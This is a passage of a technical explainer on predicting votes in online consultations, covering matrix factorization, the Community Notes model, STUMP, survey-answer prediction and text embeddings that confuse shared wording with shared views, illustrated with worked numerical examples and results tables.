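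In the Taiwanese conversation about Uber, the first axis separated supporters of Uber from opponents and accounted for 22% of the variance in the votes. The second axis accounted for 6.2% and seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation. The map left out about 72% of the variance, though some of that was probably noise. Supporters and opponents still supported some of the same statements, including one on requiring drivers to have liability insurance.

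### Learning the vectors directly

Factorization gives every person and every statement a short list of random numbers, then adjusts the numbers until they reproduce the recorded votes, so missing votes don't need to be filled in. The standard version that Lequeu and colleagues tested multiplies each number in a person's list by the matching number in a statement's list and adds the products. The sigmoid of this sum, called the dot product, is the predicted probability that the person votes agree on the statement.

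A person at (1.0, 0.5) and a statement at (0.8, −0.4) have a dot product of 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.6. The sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65, which is the predicted probability that the person agrees. If the person agreed, the prediction was too low by 0.35. Training then moves each vector a small step in the direction that raises the dot product, and the size of the step is proportional to the error. With a step size of 0.1, the person moves to about (1.03, 0.49) and the statement to (0.84, −0.38), and the prediction rises to 0.66. If the person disagreed, the prediction was too high by 0.65, so the vectors move further, in the opposite direction, and the prediction falls to 0.62. The algorithm repeats this many times over all the recorded votes.

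Training ignores blanks, but people with few votes are still hard to place. A vector of two numbers can fit someone's two votes perfectly and still predict the next one badly. Modellers therefore usually add a penalty for large numbers, which pulls every vector towards zero unless a larger one fits the votes well enough to outweigh the penalty. People with few votes end up near the centre, much as they do in an uncorrected Polis map.

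The dot product plus a constant for each person and each statement can also reproduce the distance rule. The negative of the squared distance between a person at *x* and a statement at *s* is 2*xs* − *x*² − *s*². The first term is twice the product of the two positions, the second depends only on the person, and the third depends only on the statement.

### Community Notes

On the social network X, users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. Wojcik and colleagues introduced the model behind this rule in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the programme. It predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n*, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as:

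rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a constant for the general level of ratings, and *i*ᵤ is the rater's intercept, which is high for people who rate most notes helpful. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero. The note's intercept, *i*ₙ, is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it to decide which notes to publish. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the core model counts a note as helpful if its intercept is 0.40 or above and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

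Training minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times each squared intercept and 0.03 times each squared factor. The heavier penalty on intercepts means that the model explains approval by viewpoint wherever it can. To see the effect, fix *μ* at 0.5, give every rater an intercept of 0, and put the raters at −1 or 1. The best fit for three notes with ten ratings each is then:

| Ratings | Note intercept | Note factor | Result |
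|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful from five raters on each side | 0.49 | 0 | Helpful |
| Helpful from five at −1, unhelpful from five at 1 | 0 | −0.50 | Needs more ratings |
| Helpful from ten at −1 | 0.08 | −0.42 | Needs more ratings |

The note with ten helpful ratings from one side has a 100% approval rate, but the model attributes five sixths of the support to viewpoint. If those ten raters were at −0.5 instead, the intercept would be 0.22, because their viewpoint would explain less of their approval. The intercept therefore doesn't estimate how many people approve a note, and it doesn't measure how careful the raters are either. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology.

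In 2026, X's system supplements this formula with extra models for particular topics and groups of raters, filters on raters, and a requirement that a note's factor have an absolute value below 0.5 (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026, *Two Fault Lines*). It also looks for cliques of raters and waits for more ratings on some notes before settling their status, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026). All the models still represent a viewpoint with a single number. X says this is to avoid overfitting, and it expects to add dimensions as the data grow. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

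Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis is enough. They refitted the core model to X's public ratings with different numbers of axes and measured the typical error on held-out ratings. The error was 0.377 with intercepts alone, 0.309 with one axis, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. They interpreted the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions.

They also shuffled the ratings among the pairs of raters and notes, which destroyed any real pattern. The second axis still accounted for half the variance of the note factors, but it no longer improved the held-out predictions. A large share of variance is therefore poor evidence that an axis is real. Revel and Pénigaud worry that the fitting procedure may produce polarised factors even when the votes are not polarised. A held-out test can detect an axis that predicts nothing, but not whether the fit exaggerates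 the gap between two camps.

A model with too few axes can hide who supports a note. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The one-axis model treats the notes that divided raters most on the second axis as having little appeal, although raters at one end of that axis find them helpful. Adding the axis would not get these notes published under the current rule, because their intercepts are low in both versions of the model.

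### Neighbours and networks

Collaborative filtering can predict votes without learning vectors. User-based filtering finds people whose past votes resemble the participant's and combines their votes on the new statement. Statement-based filtering finds statements that drew votes similar to those on the new statement and uses the participant's votes on them.

Both versions depend on overlapping votes. To predict Chloe's vote on C, the user-based version can use only the votes of Ana, who disagreed with C, and Dev, who agreed. Chloe shares one statement with each of them and voted the opposite way both times. Ana's vote therefore suggests that Chloe will agree and Dev's that she will disagree, so the prediction is a tie. In the Remesh campus protests data, the average participant cast about 20 votes across 1,020 statements. If those statements were chosen at random, two participants would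 have about 0.4 in common on average, and most pairs would have none.

A signed-graph neural network can use longer chains of votes. It treats people and statements as points in a network, with a positive link for each agree vote and a negative link for each disagree vote, and builds each point's embedding from those of its neighbours. After several rounds, Chloe's embedding reflects votes by people who voted on none of the same statements as she did. SBGCL, the signed-graph model that Lequeu and colleagues tested, also trains on altered copies of the network so that its embeddings depend less on any single link. It had the highest balanced accuracy in their comparison but preserved approval rates and groups less well.

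### Statements without votes

None of these methods can place a statement that nobody has voted on. Polis has no average to fill the statement's column with. In factorization, the statement's vector stays at its random starting point or, if there is a penalty, goes to zero, where the dot product gives everyone a 50% chance of agreeing. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2018) point out in *Party Matters* that ideal-point models likewise cannot predict votes on new bills, and they use the text of the bill to get around this.

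When raters' positions are already known, they can help place new statements that have some votes. Andreou and Sirivianos learned raters' positions from eight topics, kept them fixed, and used half the ratings on notes about COVID and Ukraine to place those notes. The positions then helped predict the other half, and the second axis contributed more than the first on both topics. But this took about two million ratings per topic, and a newly written AI answer has no ratings.

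### Naming the axes

Votes do not determine which way the axes point. Rotating both vectors in the factorization example by 90 degrees moves the person to (−0.5, 1.0) and the statement to (0.4, 0.8), but the dot product is still 0.6. Flipping the sign of both first coordinates doesn't change the dot product either. Clinton and colleagues therefore have to fix some positions by hand, for example by putting Senator Kennedy at −1 and Senator Helms at 1. In two dimensions, they need to fix the positions of three legislators.

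Rotating or flipping the map keeps the distances between people the same, so it does not affect the opinion groups. Stretching the map changes those distances and can change the groups that clustering finds. For example, doubling every person's first coordinate and halving every statement's gives the same predictions but moves people farther apart along that axis. A penalty on the size of the vectors determines the amount of stretch but still allows the map to be rotated.

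Principal component analysis chooses the rotation that puts the largest differences in votes on the first axis, so the result depends on which statements people submit. Twenty near-identical statements about parking would pull the first axis towards parking, even if participants cared more about schools. The University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* says that the axes do not represent any particular comment or variable.

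The names people give to axes are therefore interpretations. Andreou and Sirivianos named theirs by looking at where different topics fell. On their "left/right" axis, notes about guns and Gaza were, on average, on the opposite side from notes about COVID, Ukraine, climate and immigration, which is an unfamiliar political grouping. A comparison across 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which they cite, gives the name some support. It found that X's own factor matches independent measures of left and right, but also partly matches hostility to elites.

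## How does reading the text help with statements nobody has voted on?

A new statement has no votes yet, but a language model can turn its wording into an embedding. Statements with similar embeddings often have similar supporters, so the system can use the embedding to make a first guess about where to put the statement on the map.

### From wording to a position

A text embedding contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. They reflect topic, tone and much else that doesn't affect who would agree. Most systems therefore add a projection, a grid of weights that converts the embedding into a shorter list, the same length as a person vector. The rest is ordinary factorization, with the same dot product and sigmoid. Training on votes adjusts the person vectors and the weights together, and usually leaves the language model unchanged.

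Statement C from the medical consultation is that the assistant should suggest likely diagnoses, and a new statement F is that it should name the illness a person probably has. Suppose the text embeddings have only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6) for C and (0.6, 0.8) for F. Each person vector has one number, 1 for Dev and −1 for Ben, so the projection needs two weights. If both weights start at 0, every statement is projected to 0, and each person has a predicted 50% chance of agreeing with any given statement.

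Dev agrees with C, so the prediction was too low by 0.5. With a step size of 1, and keeping Dev's vector fixed for simplicity, training adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the first weight and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the second. C moves to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. F also moves, to 0.48, even though nobody has voted on it. The predicted chance of agreeing with F is now 62% for Dev and 38% for Ben.

With a projection, Dev's vote moves every statement whose embedding overlaps with C's, whereas in plain factorization it would have moved only Dev and C. A statement whose embedding is at right angles to C's, such as (−0.6, 0.8), would have stayed at 0.

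Reading the text solves only half of the cold-start problem, because a newcomer who has not voted still has a random vector. The method also assumes that statements with similar wording get similar support, which fails when two statements differ only by a "not".

### Predicting votes on bills

Researchers first used this design to predict how legislators would vote on new bills. Kornilova and colleagues trace it to 2011, when Gerrish and Blei used topics that a statistical model had found in the text of bills. In 2016, Kraft and colleagues replaced the topics with the average embedding of a bill's words. Kornilova and colleagues' model represents each bill and each legislator as 25 numbers, multiplies the matching numbers, and adds up the products using learned weights.

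Earlier researchers had trained and tested their models within a single two-year session of Congress. Kornilova and colleagues trained theirs on 2005–2012 and also tested it on the two sessions that followed. The table gives the percentage of votes each version predicted correctly:

| Information about the bill | 2005–2012, held out | 2013–2014 | 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always predict yes) | 68.3 | 65.9 | 61.1 |
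| Text of a summary | 83.2 | 77.5 | 69.6 |
| Sponsors' parties | 80.9 | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Text and sponsors' parties | 86.2 | 83.6 | 71.0 |

Predictions from the text beat always guessing "yes" by 15 points within the training years but by only 9 in 2015–2016. Kornilova and colleagues attribute the drop to which party controls the agenda. About three quarters of the bills that reach a vote have a sponsor from the party in power, so a model trained under one majority sees mostly that party's bills on each topic. It can learn to treat tax bills as Republican bills, which stops working when the majority changes. In 2013–2014, the sponsors' parties alone predicted votes better than the text alone.

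A model trained on one consultation could make the same mistake in another if it has learned which side usually writes about a topic. A platform could also use the earlier votes of a statement's author, much as Kornilova and colleagues use the party of a bill's sponsor. Those votes would be a less reliable guide on Polis, where some people may submit views they do not hold.

### STUMP and the promise of few votes

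Konya, Turan and colleagues illustrate how little of a very large vote matrix people could fill. If everyone on Earth contributed one item and then spent a whole year voting on another item every ten seconds, they would fill 0.04% of the cells, and the rest would have to be predicted.

STUMP, which Konya, Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied the projection design to this problem. In the form that Lequeu and colleagues give, the predicted probability that participant *i* agrees with statement *j* is:

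σ(*u*ᵢ · *W*ᵀ*e*ⱼ)

Here *e*ⱼ is the statement's text embedding, *W* is the projection, *u*ᵢ is the person vector and σ is the sigmoid. The person vectors start with random values. The original model also learned a projection for the context of each consultation, which Lequeu and colleagues left out because only the Remesh data include contexts. Konya, Qiu and colleagues wanted to use votes from one group, context or language to help make predictions in another. For example, if a text model gives a French sentence and its German translation similar embeddings, votes on one can help predict votes on the other.

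Their main claim is about data efficiency, which they define as *NK*/*n*, where *N* is the number of participants, *K* is the number of views to estimate for each participant, and *n* is the number of responses the platform has to collect. They report that this ratio grows in proportion to *n* because the number of responses needed from each person stays constant.

The number of matrix cells filled per vote grows in proportion to the number of participants if each participant writes one statement, as on Remesh, and five votes per person are enough. A hundred participants cast 500 votes to fill a matrix of 10,000 cells, or 20 cells per vote. A thousand participants cast 5,000 votes to fill a million cells, or 200 per vote.

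But the ratio counts every cell the model fills, whether or not the prediction is correct. A model that predicted "agree" everywhere would have the same data efficiency. The claim is therefore interesting only if predictions stay accurate as the matrix grows. This is difficult in the larger consultation because each of its thousand statements still gets only five votes on average, which gives a rough approval rate such as "three out of five". The model has to predict the missing votes from similar statements and similar people.

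To test the idea, Konya, Qiu and colleagues measured STUMP's performance on several basic ways of collecting responses, combined these into two complete sampling schedules, and found the same scaling in both. They wrote in an early abstract that efficiency "grows boundlessly", but dropped the phrase from the final version.

Five votes per person were enough for plain accuracy, but balanced accuracy kept improving with more votes. If each person has to cast sixteen votes, a thousand participants yield about 62 cells per vote, compared with 200 at five votes each. Efficiency would still grow with scale, but from a lower starting point.

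The STUMP model itself is now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still in use. By 2023, according to Konya, Schirch and colleagues, Remesh's main model combined a language model with learned person vectors, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies STUMP as the basis of Remesh's predictions. Remesh uses these predictions to pick a few responses such that every participant has at least one they prefer to nearly all the others. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which the organisers calculated each group's level of agreement from a matrix that included predicted votes.

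Lequeu and colleagues rebuilt STUMP with two different text models: LaBSE, a multilingual model with 110 million parameters, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model that Blair and colleagues had trained on preferences. They also tried starting each person vector from the embeddings of the statements that person had voted on, which did not improve the results.

### Half a century of survey answers

Kim and Lee tested their survey model with different amounts of data about each question, which shows more clearly when text helps. Their General Social Survey data span 33 rounds between 1972 and 2021. Alpaca-7B, an open language model from 2023, turns each question into 4,096 numbers, and a projection reduces these to 50. Each respondent and each survey year also gets 50 numbers, which start at random and change during training.

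The model joins the three lists into one list of 150 numbers, *x*₀, and passes it through three "cross layers", each of which computes:

*x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*₀ ⊙ (*W*ₗ*x*ₗ + *b*ₗ) + *x*ₗ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying numbers in matching positions, and *W*ₗ and *b*ₗ are learned weights. Suppose one number is high for questions about vaccine mandates, another for conservative respondents and a third for pandemic years. One layer can multiply the conservative number by the pandemic number, and the next can multiply that product by the vaccine-mandate number. The model can then predict that conservatism affects answers about vaccine mandates more during a pandemic. Three ordinary layers and a sigmoid turn the output of these layers into a probability.

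In each test, Kim and Lee divided the data into ten parts, trained the model on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. The last column gives the share of cases in which the predicted percentage of people agreeing was within five points of the real one:

| What is missing | AUC, matrix factorization | AUC, Kim and Lee's model | Within five points, Kim and Lee's model |
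|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered answers | 0.856 | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| All answers to a question in one year | 0.807 | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| All answers to a question in every year | cannot predict | 0.701 | 17.5% |

Kim and Lee's model has a tiny advantage over factorization for scattered answers, a larger one for missing years, and the largest for questions with little data. When a question appeared in only one training year, factorization missed the real percentage by 21.5 points on average, compared with 5.1 for Kim and Lee's model.

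It would be a mistake to credit all of this to the text. Kim and Lee's model also has year embeddings and cross layers, which factorization lacks. When they added question text to factorization and changed nothing else, the AUC did not improve. It went from 0.856 to 0.853 or 0.854 for scattered answers, depending on the type of text embedding, and from 0.728 to 0.723 for missing years. (Factorization scored lower on missing years in this comparison than in the main one, and so did Kim and Lee's own model, at 0.829.)

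Kim and Lee suspect that these versions of factorization process text poorly. How these versions use the text may also matter. They fit each question's vector to reproduce both the answers and the features of the wording, with equal weight on each, so part of the vector describes words unrelated to opinion, which a projection can ignore.

The size of the projection helps explain why text adds so little when data are plentiful. The projection has 4,096 × 50 = 204,800 weights for 3,699 questions, which in principle is enough to place almost every question wherever best fits its answers. For a question with thousands of answers, the model can do much the same as factorization. The wording matters when a question has few answers or none, but with so many weights, the model can fit the old questions without learning a rule that works for new ones.

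### What shuffling shows

Kim and Lee also tested how much the trained model's predictions for missing years depended on each set of embeddings by shuffling one set at a time. Shuffling the question embeddings lowered the AUC from 0.857 to 0.509, barely better than guessing. Shuffling the respondent embeddings lowered it to 0.720, and shuffling the year embeddings lowered it to 0.849.

The first result is not strong evidence for the value of text, because the text embedding is the only input that identifies the question. If each question had an arbitrary code instead, shuffling the codes would do the same damage.

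When given the wrong respondent's embedding, the model keeps about three fifths of its advantage over guessing, presumably because it can still predict which answers are popular. Much of the AUC of 0.701 for new questions may also come from predicting which ones most people would agree with.

### A check against outside polls

Held-out answers can't test the model's predictions for years when the General Social Survey didn't ask a question. Kim and Lee therefore compared the predictions with polls by Gallup, Pew and others in the Roper Center's archive. In 579 cases, the General Social Survey and an outside poll had asked a matching question in the same year, and their results differed by 11.2 percentage points on average. The model's predictions differed from the outside polls by 11.3 points in those cases, and by 12.0 points in 624 cases where the General Social Survey had not asked the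 question.

The model therefore agrees with outside polls almost as well as the survey does. This is encouraging, but the test is imprecise because the real surveys themselves differ by 11 points. Some of that gap may come from how the questions were matched. Kim and Lee had a language model check each pair by asking whether a yes to one question would generally imply a yes to the other, which can be true of questions that are not the same. The comparison with outside polls also covers only missing years, not questions that the survey never asked.

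For statements nobody has voted on, the choice of language model made a large difference. The AUC was 0.573 with RoBERTa-large, 0.661 with GPT-J-6B and 0.701 with Alpaca-7B. All three models are old as of 2026, so a current one might do better. But Kim and Lee chose the hidden questions at random from a survey that repeats the same themes, and they warn that the result may not hold for a subject the survey has never covered, such as K-pop.

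The model was less accurate for people with less education, racial minorities and political independents. Reading the text does not seem to be the main reason, because factorization, which does not use the text, showed similar gaps.

### Beliefs from a debate site

Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, used much sparser data from Debate.org, a forum where users argued for or against a proposition and voted on other people's debates. The dataset has 197,306 votes by 40,280 users on 59,986 debates, or about five votes per user and three per debate. Only about 0.008% of possible user-debate pairs have a vote, so methods that rely on votes alone have very little to learn from.

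They turned each vote into a sentence, such as "I agree with the following: Abortion is morally justified." Then they formed triplets from an anchor belief, a belief that people who held the anchor also often held, and a belief that was either the anchor's opposite or common among people who held the opposite. Training moved the anchor closer to the shared belief than to the opposing one. The training changed the language model itself, so there was no separate projection.

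A user's position is the average of the embeddings of their beliefs, not a separately trained vector, so a single vote is enough to give someone a position. To predict a vote on a new debate, the model embeds "I agree" and "I disagree" versions of the title and picks the one nearer to the user. For example, if a user's two beliefs are at (1, 0) and (3, 2), the user is at (2, 1). If the "agree" version is at (2, 3) and the "disagree" version is at (5, 1), their distances from the user are 2 and 3, so the model predicts agreement.

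Lee and colleagues hid a fifth of the debates at a time and tested users who had votes in both parts:

| Method | Accuracy on new debates |
|---|---|
| Always pick the more common side | 53.2% |
| Text model before training on votes | 56.5% |
| Text model after training on votes | 59.0% |

The gain is small. The trained model also ordered 95% of its training triplets correctly but only 67% of new ones, which suggests that it memorised many combinations of beliefs that did not generalise.

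Its errors are at least predictable. Lee and colleagues divide the difference between the two distances by the smaller one, and call the result relative dissonance. In the example it is (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5. Accuracy was about 50% when relative dissonance was close to 0 and rose in a straight line to nearly 100% at about 1.5. A platform could use this measure to decide when to predict and when to ask the person, although the overall accuracy of 59% implies that most debates had a relative dissonance near 0.

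Accuracy was higher for users with more votes, and higher for debates on religion and philosophy than for debates on sports and games. It was lower for users whose beliefs were spread widely across the space. Averaging represents these users poorly because someone with strong views in opposite directions ends up in the middle, near beliefs they may not hold.

These users are also an unusual sample. They were mostly American, had joined an online debate site, and chose which debates to vote on, not all of which were about policy. Their votes can show that a belief space has some predictive power, but not how well it would work for the public or for a consultation on one policy.

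### When the votes run out

Kim and Lee recommend conventional methods, including factorization, when a fairly complete matrix has only scattered gaps. By that logic, text should help much more in the Remesh consultation on campus protests, where the average statement received six votes, than in Bowling Green, where the average was about 250, which is probably enough to place a statement without reading it.

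Completely new statements remain the hardest case. Kim and Lee's model came within ten points of the real level of agreement for only 34% of the questions it had never seen. When it had answers to a question from a single earlier or later year, its average error was about five points, so real answers helped far more than the question's wording did. But a round of the General Social Survey has about 2,100 respondents on average, so this comparison doesn't show whether 20 votes on a new statement would be enough for a platform.

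## Do text embeddings measure agreement or similar wording?

Text embeddings mostly measure whether two texts discuss the same subject in similar words. Developers train embedding models mainly for tasks such as search, which reward placing texts on the same subject close together. Blair and colleagues call this semantic similarity. A consultation needs preferential similarity, where two texts are close if the same person would approve both.

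Their opening example starts with the opinion that "it" (apparently abortion) should be legal, and that religion has no place in politics if people truly want to be free. A distractor changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", which reverses the opinion but keeps almost all the words. A matching statement rephrases the original opinion as a call for secular laws in the name of freedom. Sentence-T5-XL, an open embedding model from 2022, gives the distractor a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the original and the match 0.82. A platform that predicted votes from these scores would wrongly predict that the author prefers the reversed opinion to the rephrased one.

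Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, had already found that embedding models group texts well by topic but struggle to separate opposing views. They retrained one of the models on arguments for and against controversial claims. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight recent models on pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent. On average, the models placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to its paraphrase in 23% of cases.

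### Two parts of a similarity score

Blair and colleagues explain the mistake by splitting the similarity score into two parts. When embeddings have length 1, their cosine similarity equals their dot product. Suppose we could rotate the space so that the first few numbers of every embedding describe stance and values, and the rest describe wording, style and everything else that doesn't affect approval. Rotation doesn't change the dot product, so the similarity is the sum of a preference part, calculated from the first group of numbers, and what the researchers call a nuisance part, calculated from the rest.

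Let *a* be the anchor, *p* the statement its author prefers and *n* the other statement. With S for the first group of numbers and T for the second, the two similarities are:

cos(*a*, *p*) = *a*_S · *p*_S + *a*_T · *p*_T

cos(*a*, *n*) = *a*_S · *n*_S + *a*_T · *n*_T

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the margin:

cos(*a*, *p*) − cos(*a*, *n*) = *a*_S · (*p*_S − *n*_S) + *a*_T · (*p*_T − *n*_T) = Δ_S + Δ_T

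The model orders the triplet correctly when the margin is positive. In the example about legality, the margin is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. We can't observe its two parts, but suppose the preference part is +0.10 and the nuisance part is −0.15. The embeddings would then reflect the author's view, but the shared wording would outweigh it. Multiplying the nuisance part by any weight below two thirds would make the margin positive. A weight of one half, for example, would give 0.10 − 0.075 = +0.025.

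Even without the nuisance part, the dot product would differ from an ideal-point model, which ranks statements by their distance from the participant. Suppose a participant is at 0.3 on a preference axis, a moderate statement is at 0.4 and an extreme one is at 0.9. The ideal-point model ranks the moderate statement higher because it is only 0.1 away. The dot product ranks the extreme statement higher because 0.3 × 0.9 is more than 0.3 × 0.4. The two rankings agree when whole embeddings of length 1 are compared, but the preference parts of those embeddings can have different lengths, so rankings based on those parts alone can still differ.

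### Why ordinary votes can't separate them

For each participant in the Remesh and Polis datasets, Blair and colleagues sorted the statements the participant had voted on into fifths by similarity to the participant's own text. Approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar, and rose steadily in between. This held for all four embedding models they tried, so similarity carries some information about approval.

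This doesn't show which part of the score is responsible. In the medical consultation, Ana wants a cautious assistant and might write about refusing questions and seeing a doctor. People who share her view will probably use the same words, while people who want a freer assistant will write about diagnoses and doses. A model that only matched words would still give high scores to many statements Ana approves, so the total score would rise with approval whether it reflected her views, her vocabulary or both.

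### Rewriting statements to set wording against views

To separate the two explanations, Blair and colleagues built 875 hard triplets from participants' own texts, with up to 100 from each dataset. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite each text as a distractor, which expressed the opposite view in nearly the same words, and as a match, which expressed the same view in different words. If Ana had written that the assistant should refuse medical questions, the distractor might be that it should never refuse medical questions, and the match might be that people with symptoms need a doctor, not a chatbot.

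Sentence-T5-XL ordered 48.3% of these hard triplets correctly, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 65.2% of the triplets from real votes and ratings. BGE-large, another widely used model, ordered 59.2% of the real-data triplets correctly but only 6.3% of the hard ones, so it chose the opposing view in about 94% of the hard triplets.

BGE-large's two scores suggest that a model can do moderately well on real votes just by following the wording. Blair and colleagues go further, concluding that the signal on real data comes almost entirely from the nuisance part. The hard triplets don't establish this, because they make the difference in wording as large as possible. In a real triplet, the preference part might be +0.10 and the nuisance part only +0.02, so the model would be right mainly because of the author's views. The same model would still fail if a rewrite pushed the nuisance part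 to −0.15. The researchers also find that a projection learned from a topic's votes can recover a good deal of preference information from the same untuned embeddings.

The score of 6.3% also depends on how hard the test is. In Cao's tests, BGE-large ranked a paraphrase above a simple negation 80% of the time. On a harder benchmark that combines negation with antonyms, it picked the right paraphrase out of three candidates 65% of the time. Many of the paraphrases in the first test share words with the original, whereas the matches in the hard triplets share very few. So the model can often handle a "not", but it usually fails when the only statement that shares the original's view is worded very differently.

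Cao's remedy supports the idea that the information is present but has too little weight. He left the models unchanged and multiplied each number in their embeddings by a weight, giving more weight to numbers that helped distinguish paraphrases from negations. With weights learned from 200 examples, the average score of eight models on the harder benchmark rose from 59% to 74%.

Newer models don't solve the problem by themselves. On the real triplets, Voyage-4-large, a commercial model from 2026, scored 60.5%, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 62.9%, both below sentence-T5-XL. Some models accept instructions, so Blair and colleagues asked one based on Qwen2 to find statements with the same stance and underlying values. It scored 53.8%, the same as with its standard instruction for web searches.

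### Training on the conflict

If shared wording misleads a model, one remedy is to train it on examples in which shared wording points to the wrong answer. Blair and colleagues call this decorrelated preference tuning. The method has four steps:

1. They collect 2,000 political and social issues from the Habermas Machine data and Kialo, a debate website, using GPT-4o-mini to remove unsuitable topics.
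2. Claude Sonnet 4 writes five opinions on each issue, from strongly supportive to strongly opposed.
3. GPT-4o rewrites each sampled opinion as a match and a distractor, using the same instructions as for the test triplets.
4. The embedding model trains on 750 of these triplets, chosen at random.

The Bradley-Terry loss measures how wrong the model is on each triplet. It uses the sigmoid to turn the margin *m* into a probability that the author prefers the match, then takes the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss is log(1 + e^(−*m*)). In the example about legality, the margin of −0.05 gives a probability of 49% and a loss of 0.718. Raising the margin to +0.025 lowers the loss to 0.681. Training makes many small changes to the model that reduce the average loss.

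Fine-tuning trains only low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the model's grids of weights, and leaves the original weights fixed. For a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, which has a million weights, a rank-16 adapter adds the product of a 1,000-by-16 grid and a 16-by-1,000 grid, which together have only 32,000 numbers to learn. Larger adapters did worse, and at rank 64, accuracy on real data fell to 63.8%, below that of the untuned model. Blair and colleagues think the extra capacity started to overwrite useful parts of the original embedding.

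Training takes 46 steps of 16 triplets each and less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Blair and colleagues chose the number of triplets, the learning rate and the adapter size using separate validation data, apparently from the same eleven datasets. Real votes therefore somewhat influenced the result, even though the model never trained on them.

Training is deliberately stopped before the model fits the triplets as well as it can. In the invented example, ignoring the nuisance part of −0.15 leaves a margin of 0.10, but giving it a weight of −1 raises the margin to 0.25 and lowers the loss further. A model trained for too long could therefore learn to favour statements because their wording is unlike the participant's. That would help on hard triplets but hurt in a consultation where people who agree often use the same words.

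### What the theorem proves

Blair and colleagues also prove that hard triplets reward a model for paying less attention to wording. Let λ be the weight on the nuisance part, so that ordinary cosine similarity has λ = 1, and let *R*(λ) be the average Bradley-Terry loss when the margin is Δ_S + λΔ_T. The theorem has one main condition. Among triplets with the same preference-related numbers, the average of Δ_T must never be positive, and it must be negative for at least some such sets of triplets. Then:

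*R*(λ) < *R*(1) for every λ from 0 up to, but not including, 1

The proof starts at λ = 0, where the margin is Δ_S alone. A small increase in λ changes a triplet's loss at the rate −Δ_T / (1 + e^Δ_S). Within each group of triplets that share the same preference-related numbers, Δ_S is fixed and Δ_T is zero or negative on average, so the average rate is zero or positive. In some groups the average Δ_T is negative, so the overall loss is rising at λ = 0. Because the loss is convex in λ, its slope never decreases, and the loss keeps rising up to λ = 1. Every weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1 therefore gives a lower loss than a weight of 1.

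In the invented example, the loss is 0.718 at a weight of 1, 0.681 at 0.5 and 0.644 at 0. The loss is still falling as the weight reaches 0, so it must be even lower at some weights just below 0. Early stopping is meant to prevent this overcorrection.

The theorem describes a scorer with a single adjustable weight on the nuisance part, but the adapters can change an embedding in many other ways. Its condition also describes the synthetic triplets, not real votes. In a real consultation, wording often helps identify the preferred statement, so a model that ignored it might do worse. Whether the training improves predictions of real votes therefore has to be tested.

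### Results on real votes

Blair and colleagues applied the method to four embedding models. The figures for real data are averages over the eleven datasets, and all figures are percentages of triplets in the right order:

| Model | Hard triplets, before | Hard triplets, after | Real data, before | Real data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 48.3 | 80.0 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| E5-large-v2 | 26.7 | 78.7 | 60.4 | 63.0 |
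| BGE-large | 6.3 | 32.8 | 59.2 | 61.1 |
| All-mpnet-base | 8.2 | 27.4 | 57.8 | 58.6 |

Every model improved on both tests, but large gains on the hard triplets led to only small gains on real data. E5-large-v2 gained 52 points on the triplets and less than 3 on real data. Even in the example about legality, the tuned sentence-T5-XL gets the order right by only 0.81 to 0.79.

In eight of the eleven datasets, the tuned model still outperformed every other embedding model tested. The model that Ghafouri and colleagues trained to distinguish stances averaged 58.5%, but it was not built on sentence-T5-XL, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better.

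The training made predictions more accurate for 51.6% of test participants and less accurate for 31.2%, with no change for the other 17.2%. The median gain was 0.9 points, less than half the average of 2.0. Some of the individual losses are probably noise, because accuracy for a person with only ten triplets drops ten points when the model gets one more of them wrong. But a platform that adopted the tuned model should still expect worse predictions for a sizeable minority of users.

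Triplet accuracy fell in three datasets:

| Dataset | Before | After | Average change per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot survey | 69.7% | 65.9% | +0.4 points |
| Remesh, right to assemble | 69.9% | 69.5% | +1.0 points |
| Polis, universal basic income | 69.2% | 61.9% | +3.0 points |

The last column counts each participant equally. In the basic income dataset, the test that counts triplets found a statistically significant difference. That test detects changes in either direction, so the difference was probably a loss.

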